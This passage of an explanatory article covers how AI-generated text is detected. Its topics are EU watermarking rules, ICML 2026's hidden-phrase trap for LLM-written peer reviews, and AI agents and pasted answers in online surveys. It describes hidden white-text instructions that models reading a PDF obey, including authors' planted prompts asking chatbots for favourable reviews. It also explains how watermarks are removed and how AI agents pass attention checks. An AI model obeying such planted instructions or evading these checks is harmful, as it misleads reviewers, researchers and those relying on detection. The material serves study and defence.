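Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out in June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, and it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. For text, signatories that provide AI systems commit to these rules:

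- They must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Free-form text means plain characters, such as a chat reply, and a watermark alone is enough for it. A PDF or Word file also needs digitally signed metadata.
- They must offer a free way to detect their marks. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge some heavy users.
- They may restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts until more reliable methods exist. The experts include regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations.
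- By 2 February 2027 they must adopt a way for their detectors to work together, so that people don't have to try each provider's tool separately.

The Code requires providers to demonstrate "low error rates" but sets no maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may test against their own. The Code describes 200 tokens as long enough for at least a basic level of reliability, but in an experiment by Nemecek and colleagues, 61% of marked passages of that length went undetected.

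Restricting access to experts has a good purpose, since a public watermark detector with a high miss rate would have added to the confusion over the Commonwealth prize stories. But it also means that a university can test a student's essay when the student can't repeat the test. The Code offers some protection by letting anyone who runs a check ask for a digitally signed record that includes the time and a fingerprint of the text. A student could at least use this record to confirm that the university submitted the right essay.

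### Which providers mark their text

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for providers.

Google has watermarked text in its consumer Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic started watermarking text with the Claude models it launched after 2 August, then added older ones. By 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, six of which may not carry the mark reliably under some settings. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide because it has no durable way to limit them to Europe. Anthropic says it uses a version of SynthID-Text, although InfoQ described Claude's watermark as the favoured-set kind.

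OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that it covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and that customers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in anywhere. A student in London or New York who uses ChatGPT will therefore usually get unmarked text. OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, and is giving researchers access to the detector first.

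*TextGrain* combines elements of the favoured-set method with a method that, like SynthID-Text, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this combination gives a detector less evidence. OpenAI's technical report on textGrain came without code, so *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a different watermarking method, uses a version of textGrain rebuilt from the written description, with some settings guessed.

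Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed the provider section, but the Commission's list doesn't show whether their systems mark text. InfoQ's August account of Meta's marking covers only metadata and image watermarks. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, so any provider that still leaves the text of a covered system unmarked now risks a fine.

### What a mark proves

A Claude watermark shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Anthropic says the mark contains nothing that identifies a user or an organisation. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders can't confirm this, because a provider could secretly give each customer a different key.

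Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a mark could appear on human writing that Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated. The risk is much higher for translation than for proofreading. If a model replaced 40 tokens while correcting the grammar of a 1,000-token human essay, the favoured-set method would find about 506 favoured tokens, for a z-score of 0.4. If the model translated the whole essay, it would choose every token, so about 650 would be favoured and the z-score would be 9.5. A novelist who writes in Portuguese and uses Claude to translate the book could therefore produce a text with an easily detected mark, despite having invented every scene.

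The opposite also happens: someone who takes only an idea or a yes-or-no answer from a chatbot leaves no mark.

Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates by mid-August, according to The Next Web (2026). Nemecek and colleagues found no provider that had disclosed how it calibrates its detector. Someone who disputes a detector's result has to rely on the company that produced the result.

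### Why a missing mark proves so little

Unmarked text may come from a model that doesn't add watermarks, or the passage may be too short or too heavily edited for the detector to find the watermark. Open-weight models are the hardest problem, because users can turn the watermark off. The Code encourages developers to build watermarking into their models, but it can't bind everyone who downloads them.

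In the earlier university example, 1,000 of 10,000 essays were AI-written. Suppose half of those came from a provider whose detector catches 39% of them, the other half came from models without that provider's mark, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of all other essays. It would flag about 200 AI essays and 90 human ones. Of the 9,710 essays it didn't flag, 800 would still be AI-written. An essay would have a 10% chance of being AI-written before the test and an 8.2% chance after passing it.

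### Can anyone build a mark that lasts?

People can forge text watermarks, and they can also remove them, sometimes without meaning to. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports a warning from researchers that tampering can lead people to trust text they shouldn't.

Better engineering can make watermarks harder to remove, but Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) that, under certain assumptions, "strong" watermarks, which nobody can erase without making the text noticeably worse, are impossible. Someone without the key can remove the mark if they can judge whether an altered text is still as good as the original and can make alterations that often preserve its quality. A long series of those alterations must also be able to lead to almost any other good text.

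The proof relies on marked texts being rare among all the good texts a person might write. They have to be rare, or the detector would constantly flag text that was never watermarked. Someone who can change a marked text into what is effectively a random good text will therefore almost certainly end up with an unmarked one.

The assumptions are realistic for a short essay, since most people can tell whether a paragraph still makes sense. They are harder to satisfy for a long engineering report, where a small change could introduce an error that only a specialist would notice. Nemecek and colleagues rightly note that the theorem refutes the claim that marks are permanent but doesn't show that removing them is easy. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that editing weakened the mark in OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic says that light editing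 probably won't remove Claude's mark completely but that replacing every word will. It adds that the result is then arguably no longer AI-generated, which may be true of the wording, though the argument could still be entirely Claude's.

Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* suggests the more modest goal of making evasion harder, so that people can identify most output from popular models. On this view, a watermark is worthwhile if it catches ordinary use, even though a determined person can defeat it. This is a good argument for marking casual AI text online, but a weaker one for exams and prizes, where people who break the rules have a reason to hide their AI use. Brookings itself expects watermarks to be of limited use when the stakes are high.

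Watermarks may be more useful for measuring AI use across many texts than for judging one. In an article carried by KQ2, a researcher named Susser compares this to testing wastewater for Covid-19, which shows how widespread the virus is without showing who has it. The university in the earlier example, where every AI essay came from the marked model, would get 480 flags. If it knew that the detector catches 39% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it could correctly estimate that 10% of the essays were AI-written. But if students' editing had reduced the detection rate to 20% without the university's knowledge, the same 480 flags would mean that 20% were AI-written. Estimating AI use this way therefore still requires error rates that providers haven't published.

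### Text that a human has reviewed

The marks discussed so far are invisible to readers, but Article 50(4) requires a visible label on AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the Commission's draft guidelines defined public interest broadly, including health, the environment, politics and science. The rule would not normally cover a student's essay or a short story, so the Act doesn't require the writer to tell a teacher or a prize jury about AI use.

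Publishers don't need to label AI text that has gone through human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the draft guidelines, this exemption is narrow. The European Commission adopted the final version, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July.

If a European newspaper had published Druckenmiller's op-ed, it would probably have been exempt from telling readers that AI helped write it. The subject was clearly of public interest, but editors would have reviewed the piece and the paper would have taken responsibility for it. The provider's duty to watermark has no such exemption for edited articles, so the text could still have carried a hidden mark.

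There is a reasonable case for treating reviewed text differently. An AI label warns readers that nobody may have checked what a machine wrote, and they need that warning less when an editor has checked the text and a publisher can be sued over mistakes. Readers would also soon ignore the labels if every article that had passed through a grammar tool carried one. However, it is hard to verify that the review happened.

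Under the Code, media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy that includes at least the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the staff and procedures they use for review. They must also publish a contact for the person, company or department responsible. They don't have to document the review of any individual text, although they may choose to.

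The record need not name a human, since a company can hold editorial responsibility. It also can't show whether anyone read a particular article before it was published. A regulator can check that a policy exists and that the people in it are real, and can sometimes show that the promised review was impossible. If a website publishes 400 AI-drafted articles a day and has two editors working eight hours each, they have 2.4 minutes per article, which is barely enough time to read one, let alone check its facts. At 20 articles a day, they would have 48 minutes for each, and the regulator couldn't tell from the policy whether they used that time.

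A watermark detector can't show whether an editor checked an article's facts and found nothing wrong or approved it unread, because the watermark is the same in both cases.

Besides saving publishers money, the Code's light requirements help protect confidential sources, which a log of every editorial decision could expose. The Code expressly protects media freedom and source information. Publishers could keep the AI draft, the published version and the name of the editor who approved it at little cost. California already requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report. With those records, a regulator could choose a few recent articles and ask the editor how they had checked specific claims. For example, an editor who had phoned a hospital about a disputed figure could say so, and the hospital could confirm the call.

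## Peer review at ICML 2026: hidden instructions in papers

A provider's watermark is useful only if the provider adds it and lets other people test for it. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made its own mark without a provider's help, by hiding an instruction in every paper it sent out for review. The instruction was for any language model reading the paper to include two particular phrases in its answer. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model.

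Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions and accepted 27%. Its reviewers wrote about five reviews each, and area chairs, who each oversee a group of papers, used the reviews to recommend decisions. Many reviewers don't volunteer, because ICML requires every submission to have a "reciprocal reviewer", an author nominated to review other people's papers in return.

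### Two policies

ICML had banned language models from reviewing in 2025. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, describe a survey in which about 40% of past reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed some use. Only 74 people answered, but the split was wide enough that the organisers wrote two policies:

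- Policy A bans language models at every stage of reviewing, except for incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers.
- Policy B lets reviewers use a model to understand the paper, explore related work and polish their own text. They may not ask it to judge the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review.

Authors could require Policy A, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Reviewers could choose A, B or either, and half chose either. ICML's rules allowed it to assign A to reviewers who preferred B, but Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that it never did. Every reviewer who stated a preference and ended up under A had therefore agreed to it.

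Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that area chairs invited 486 extra reviewers during the review period. All of them had less choice than other reviewers, because accepting the invitation meant following Policy A's ban.

### An instruction that only a model reads

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). A reviewer who wants a chatbot to write a review will usually upload the PDF. The chatbot's software extracts all the text in the file, including white text on a white page, which human readers don't see. The model may then follow the hidden text as if the reviewer had typed it.

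Rao and colleagues tried several kinds of mark on models from 2024 and early 2025. The best, an invented citation requested in white text at the end of the paper, appeared in 98.6% of the AI reviews. Over 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them.

ICML instead built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The random draw protects honest reviewers because they can't know which phrases the organisers drew. The chance of an accidental match depends only on how many phrases are in the dictionary and how many of them the review contains. By contrast, searching for words that chatbots often use would wrongly flag anyone who naturally writes that way, and would do so every year.

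### The odds of a false match

The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2). A human review that happened to contain exactly two phrases from the dictionary would have a one in 14.4 billion chance of matching its paper's pair. ICML therefore describes the odds as below one in ten billion.

A review with *v* dictionary phrases contains *v*(*v* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten phrases make 45 pairs and raise the chance of a match to about one in 320 million.

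The organisers also needed to know the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under Policy A. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate. It can't be higher than the sum of the chances for the individual reviews:

family-wise error rate ≤ Σ *vᵢ*(*vᵢ* − 1)/2 ÷ 14.4 billion

ICML calculated a rate of 0.0001. The formula gives about this figure if, for example, every review contains eight dictionary phrases (53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion). Even a text detector that wrongly flagged only one unaided review in 10,000 would be expected to accuse about five honest reviewers across the same 53,000 reviews.

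Rao and colleagues also worked out how to handle marks that are less rare. Suppose a conference checks 10,000 reviews for one invented citation each, drawn from a list of 109,989, and wants at most a 1% chance of any false accusation. The standard approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides that 1% equally among the reviews, so each can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being falsely flagged. A single citation can't provide such strong evidence, so the conference could never flag anyone.

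They solve this by pooling the allowance. The conference counts how often any citation on the list appears in any review, before checking which citation belongs to which paper. If the total is at most 1% of the list's length, or about 1,100 appearances, it can flag every review that contains its own paper's citation and still keep the overall risk below 1%. If the total is higher, it first sets aside the reviews or citations with the most appearances.

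These calculations rule out coincidence but not every innocent explanation. For example, a reviewer who discovered the hidden text might quote it in the review as a warning. A person therefore checked every flagged review before ICML acted.

A confirmed match shows that a model read the paper and that some of its output reached the review, but not whose opinion the review contains. A reviewer could write all the criticisms, then give the model the paper and the draft and ask it only to improve the English, which would still break Policy A.

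### What the check found and missed

In March 2026 ICML announced that it had found 795 reviews by 506 people who had broken Policy A. It deleted those reviews. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases, and deleted all their reviews.

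The true number of violations was certainly higher than the 795 reviews detected. In ICML's tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. If the rate were exactly 80%, 795 detections would imply about 1,000 reviews in which someone had uploaded the paper and pasted in the answer. The check could not detect anyone who pasted only their own draft into a chatbot, or who read a model's opinion and wrote the review themselves. Agarwal and colleagues say the method is not difficult to circumvent and was public for almost the whole review period. They expected to catch mainly careless people.

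Kim and colleagues compared the results with an anonymous survey and with Pangram's verdicts on samples of reviews.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported a banned use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 52% | 65% |

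The Pangram figures cover reviewers whom ICML randomly assigned to a policy. Some of the 52% may reflect grammar tools that Policy A tolerates, since Pangram's "mixed" verdict counts as non-human here.

About 11,000 people reviewed under Policy A, so the check caught fewer than 5% of them. The survey left out people already caught. If its respondents were typical of the rest, about 2,900 people broke the ban and ICML identified fewer than one in five of them. But fewer than one in ten of the people eligible for the survey answered it, and people who break rules may be less willing to answer questions about doing so.

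### Did the ban change the reviews?

ICML randomly chose 1,686 papers, a tenth of those whose authors allowed Policy B, and moved them to Policy A. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in outcomes. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to A and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews of papers that stayed under B were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated those reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length removed half of that gap.

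A second experiment assigned individual reviewers to a policy at random and compared reviews of the same paper. Again, the scores were practically identical.

The experiments tested policies that many people didn't follow, so the results don't show that AI assistance makes no difference to a reviewer's judgment. By Pangram's count, the share of reviews with some AI text differed by only 13 percentage points between the randomly assigned groups. The second experiment could have missed a difference in average scores of up to about 0.07 points. If a 13-percentage-point difference in AI use produced a difference that large, AI use itself could be changing scores by half a point. The results are better evidence that authors gained or lost little from the policy they got.

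### Objections to the trap

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports complaints about a similar check at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another leading machine learning conference. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, objected to "a trap that presumes bad faith" and said it damages the relationship peer review depends on.

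The deception seems mild, because the hidden text has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper without a model. ICML's reviewers could also have learned about the method in advance. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) suggests that covert marks might be the most ethical defence against AI reviews. Nihar Shah, who helped invent the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". He isn't a neutral judge of that support, though some respondents to the later survey praised the check.

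However, reviewers can mistake a conference's hidden prompts for the authors' own, because some authors have hidden instructions in their papers asking chatbots for a favourable review. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word, which made some of the NeurIPS prompts visible, and he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted one. He reversed that decision after finding prompts in a second paper. When reviewers asked, NeurIPS told them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who didn't ask could have blamed innocent authors.

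The rejections at ICML hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If the 497 papers were as good as the average submission, about 130 would have been accepted, and a student could have lost a publication because of a co-author's review. The argument for the penalty is that ICML reviews a paper on the understanding that one of its authors will review others properly. ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties could have all their papers rejected. But co-authors had little chance to prevent a violation, since ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer. Letting a co-author take over the reviewing duties would have been fairer when one was qualified and willing.

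ICML also punished only people who had agreed to the stricter policy. The same check flagged about 1,000 reviews under Policy B, but nobody faced consequences because that policy allowed reviewers to upload a paper to a model and polish a review with one. This is defensible, since authors who insisted on Policy A were relying on a promise that the flagged reviewers broke. Still, over a third of surveyed Policy B reviewers admitted a banned use, and ICML had no comparable way to catch them, so a reviewer who expects to be tempted now has a good reason to choose B next time.

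Saha, Juneja and colleagues explain in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) why a text detector would not solve that problem. They had language models polish human reviews from 2017 or earlier without changing the content. Pangram classified 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero classified 3.4%. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations if everyone polished their reviews. A total ban is easier to enforce than a rule allowing some help, although it also forbids harmless uses.

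Finally, the check does not measure the quality of a review. ICML said it made no judgment about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. It may have deleted a thoughtful review with AI-polished sentences while keeping a careless one that a human wrote in ten minutes. ICML has separate penalties for poor reviews, but someone has to read a review closely to know that it is poor. Many survey respondents would rather hold reviewers responsible for what they sign than police the tools they use.

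### Disclosure at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) came closer to that approach in 2026. Reviewers could use language models but had to disclose it and were responsible for everything they submitted. ICLR threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references, whether or not AI had written the reviews.

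ICLR still used detectors, but only to decide which reviews to examine. According to the retrospective by ICLR (2026), organisers ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs considered this when judging the review's quality. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers whose judgments were sound just because a model had helped with the writing. A reviewer could therefore have a model do the whole review without disclosing it, and escape notice if the result was sensible.

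ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could also check them for AI use. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used Pangram's detector to classify 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi works for Pangram, but the detector classified none of ICLR's 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated.

Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% probably includes reviews that people wrote partly themselves. Polishing alone can't explain most of the 21%, because even if every ICLR reviewer had polished a human draft, a 3.1% error rate would put only about 2,300 reviews in that group. The harder cases are reviews in which a person listed the main criticisms and a model expanded them into paragraphs, because the model wrote nearly all the words but the judgment may have been human.

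Emi argues that AI made the judgments too, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. This is weak evidence, since reviewers who rely on AI may differ in other ways, such as how generous they are. ICML avoided this problem through random assignment and found no difference in scores, but its test was too diluted to rule one out.

### Signed statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026 the track's organisers required authors to state how they had used AI and to attest that they had used it only for copy-editing or similar minor changes to the text. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI.

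The organisers then ran Pangram on the 969 submissions, in passages of about 100 words. NeurIPS rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and told another 123 papers' authors to provide evidence of substantial human work or face rejection. The evidence was a version history showing the paper before and after AI use, with an analysis of what the AI had changed. The organisers argued that authors who use AI heavily should bear the burden of proof, because reviewers would otherwise have to work out which ideas were human.

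The signed statements affected how much evidence the organisers needed to reject a paper. Normally, they rejected a paper without appeal if Pangram flagged at least 90% of its passages. For authors who had denied using AI or hadn't answered the question, 50% was enough, and 22 papers fell into that group. A false denial is a good reason for a penalty, but the organisers used the detector to decide that the denial was false. An honest author whose style triggered the detector would therefore face a stricter test after truthfully saying "no AI" than an author who admitted using it for some copy-editing.

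Such authors are probably rare. The organisers ran Pangram, with its usual longer passages, on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and it flagged less than half of the text in each. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, or 18 papers in a track of this size, whose authors would have had no ordinary right of appeal.

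## Online surveys: answers that should come from people

Pollsters, social scientists and AI companies buy survey answers online from people they never meet. An answer is often a single click, which leaves no text to search for planted phrases, as a conference can do with a peer review. AI-generated answers are a poor substitute for human ones. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

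### How panels recruit and check people

Most buyers use a panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys for money. Some panel companies email invitations to suitable members. On marketplaces such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), workers choose tasks from a list, and researchers approve or reject each submission for payment. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey. Rates like that give workers a reason to hurry.

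Researchers have long tried to remove survey respondents who click without reading. An attention check includes an instruction that careless readers miss, such as one to select green in a question about favourite colours. In *Social validation of post-treatment outcomes of adults who stutter*, 2.7% of 1,141 Prolific respondents failed questions testing attention or comprehension. In a 2019 survey for *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion*, 48% of respondents failed a single attention check. A consistency check asks for the same fact twice. For *A mental model of obesity*, people typed their age in one question and picked an age group in another, and over 99% gave matching answers.

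Researchers also look for people who finish suspiciously fast, but this does little to catch people who use chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance.

Typing behaviour is more useful. Survey software can record keystrokes and pasting, as writers' typing records do. A single paste is weak evidence of AI use, since 31% of participants copied or pasted something. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged people who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, ignoring anything under ten words. They also flagged people who pasted at least once per open-ended question or admitted using AI.

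### A program that passes attention checks

Westwood (2025) tested whether a program using a language model could pass as a survey respondent. The paper, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, appeared in PNAS and covers 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions and 6,700 trials.

Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention questions 300 times each, with a different fictional identity each time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Attention questions test whether someone can follow written instructions, and language models are very good at that. Harder puzzles are a risky remedy because they could also exclude people who have less education or are answering in a second language.

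Westwood then calculated how many false respondents could have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 would have changed which candidate was ahead, and adding 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. So few were enough because the race was close. In a poll of 1,599 people, a one-point lead is about 16 people, so 16 extra respondents who all back the other candidate cancel it out.

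Nobody inserted false answers into these polls. Westwood notes that an attacker would need panel accounts and would have to be selected for the poll, and that polls that recruit by random phone number or postal address are probably immune. The trials scored the program's answers without entering them into a live survey, so they didn't test whether the program could get past typing checks.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a panel that tracks its members' identities, devices and behaviour over time. PNAS rejected the reply, one of its authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company. The objection is still sound, because Westwood showed that attention checks no longer identify humans but did not show how many programs are answering surveys.

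### False respondents and pasted answers

Unlike a program posing as a person, someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a survey is a real respondent, and may have exactly the age, job and location the researcher wanted.

A survey open to anyone with the link can quickly attract false respondents. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey launched in September 2025 that the researchers expected to draw about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

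Pasted answers are harder to interpret because, as with polished peer reviews, researchers can't tell how much of the content came from the person.

### How common is it?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published an early estimate of AI use by crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts and received 46 usable summaries. They trained a classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the same task. It labelled 46% of the new summaries as AI-written at a 50% probability threshold and 33% at a 98% threshold. They also checked the classifier against keystroke logs. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the 98% threshold.

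The estimate of 33–46% came from a tiny sample and a task that chatbots do easily. Newer measurements vary greatly between platforms. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same survey about drones and privacy on MTurk and Prolific. They flagged 41 of 49 people on MTurk (84%) but only 4 of 50 on Prolific (8%).

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, compared responses from seven platforms with those of 211 people who took the survey in person. They tried 12 tests and kept the five that many AI agents but very few in-person participants failed. The best test checked for unnatural typing. Two others used hidden instructions, as ICML's check on peer reviews did.

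| Where respondents came from | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Commercial agents with simple instructions failed the tests every time. An agent whose designer knew all the tests went undetected, but it cost more to run than the survey paid. The table doesn't show what share of respondents were false, because real people who paste in answers can also fail. Prolific's rate was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate.

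The best evidence about real people using chatbots comes from their chat histories, not from typing tests or text detectors. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined chat histories and submission records shared by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers found chats in which ChatGPT supplied or contributed to an answer during 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.0%), with no detectable increase over more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases.

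The true rate on Prolific could be higher or lower than the estimate. Studying only regular ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate, but the researchers couldn't see workers' use of other AI services, which may have lowered it, since three-quarters of these workers also used them. Xu and Malkin's 8% doesn't seriously contradict the estimate because it represents four people answering one survey with several open-ended questions.

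Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. Other workers saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, which avoided revealing who had used AI. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and the difference in average counts between lists with and without it gave an estimate of 14%, close to the direct answer.

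Even the anonymous figure looks too low. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of them had used it on a study, the same share as in the observed group, the total would be at least 43%. The observed workers may be unusual, but survey respondents may also forget that they occasionally asked a chatbot a question, or not count it as help.

### When AI raters ask an AI

AI companies use similar human judgments to train and test their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices and adjusts the main model to produce answers that score well. Raters may also judge whether answers are harmful.

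A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on its choice is no longer providing human feedback. Suppose raters copy a share *q* of their verdicts from a model and independently agree with that model on a share *a* of the rest. The developer will observe this level of agreement:

agreement = *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*

If measured agreement is 80% and nobody copies, people agree with the model 80% of the time. If raters copy 40% of their verdicts, the true figure is 67%. If they copy 60%, it is 50%, the same as choosing randomly between two answers. High agreement therefore doesn't show that humans approve of the model's behaviour unless the developer knows how much raters copy.

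Adding a second rater may not help, because two people who consult the same model will usually agree. A company that pays raters more for agreeing would reward them for copying the model's answers.

Some raters use AI despite rules against it. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing so. According to Futurism, documents from Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024 describe contributors submitting "GPT-generated thought processes" among other spam, and many of the spammers still got paid. In a statement reproduced by ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Scale AI responded that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. These cases don't show what share of ratings came from AI.

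Developers may not notice the damage from corrupt preference labels in their usual measurements. In Wu's (2026) experiments in *Aligning to Illusions*, between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupt before the reward signal fell by half, while the standard accuracy score barely changed. A few bad labels did limited harm. But labels copied from one model could all share its biases, which is a more serious problem than scattered mistakes.

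Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6% of prompts. Their study wasn't about raters using AI, but someone who always consults the same chatbot may look consistent. This filter could therefore keep the copied ratings and discard those of people who were honestly unsure.

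### What panels and AI companies can do

Panels can refuse to pay for bad work. *Nationwide public perceptions regarding the acceptance of using wastewater* reports that Qualtrics paid only participants whose data met its standards, and 11% of responses to that survey failed to meet them. But Sehgal and colleagues found that Prolific workers were paid for 99.6% of their AI-assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for other submissions. Even when the instructions clearly banned AI, researchers approved all 60 AI-assisted submissions they made a decision on.

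More than half of the assisted submissions involved answers such as choices and ratings. Prolific's optional check for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss a rater who asks a chatbot whether to click A or B.

Blocking paste had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of people still used a model, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions. A polite request may work better on a good panel. None of the 50 Prolific workers they asked to avoid AI appeared to use it, though a drop from four people to none could easily be due to chance.

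Stricter identity checks can remove honest people. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of screening 11,114 respondents to a November 2024 poll. Matching people to voter records made the results less accurate because it removed valid respondents. An identity check, like proof of personhood, also can't show who is answering the questions.

Long-term panels can do better by combining evidence from many surveys. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of unaided submissions and catches half of assisted ones. An honest worker with 1,750 submissions would get about 17 flags, with a standard deviation of 4, so banning people after one flag would ban honest workers. A worker who used AI on 200 of those submissions would get about 115 flags, more than 20 standard deviations above the honest worker's expected count. Counting flags would miss someone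 who used AI five times, but occasional users cause much less of the problem. Removing the 21 heaviest users from Sehgal and colleagues' sample cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1.0% to 0.4%.

In-person work is more expensive, but AI companies wouldn't need it for every rating. A developer could have some randomly chosen raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers in a supervised room without AI, and give similar pairs to the other raters at home. If the supervised raters agreed with the model 67% of the time and the remote raters 80%, the formula above would imply that the remote raters had copied about 40% of their verdicts. Other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap, but the supervised ratings would still measure human approval without relying on trust in the remote raters.

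## World ID: proving that an account belongs to one human

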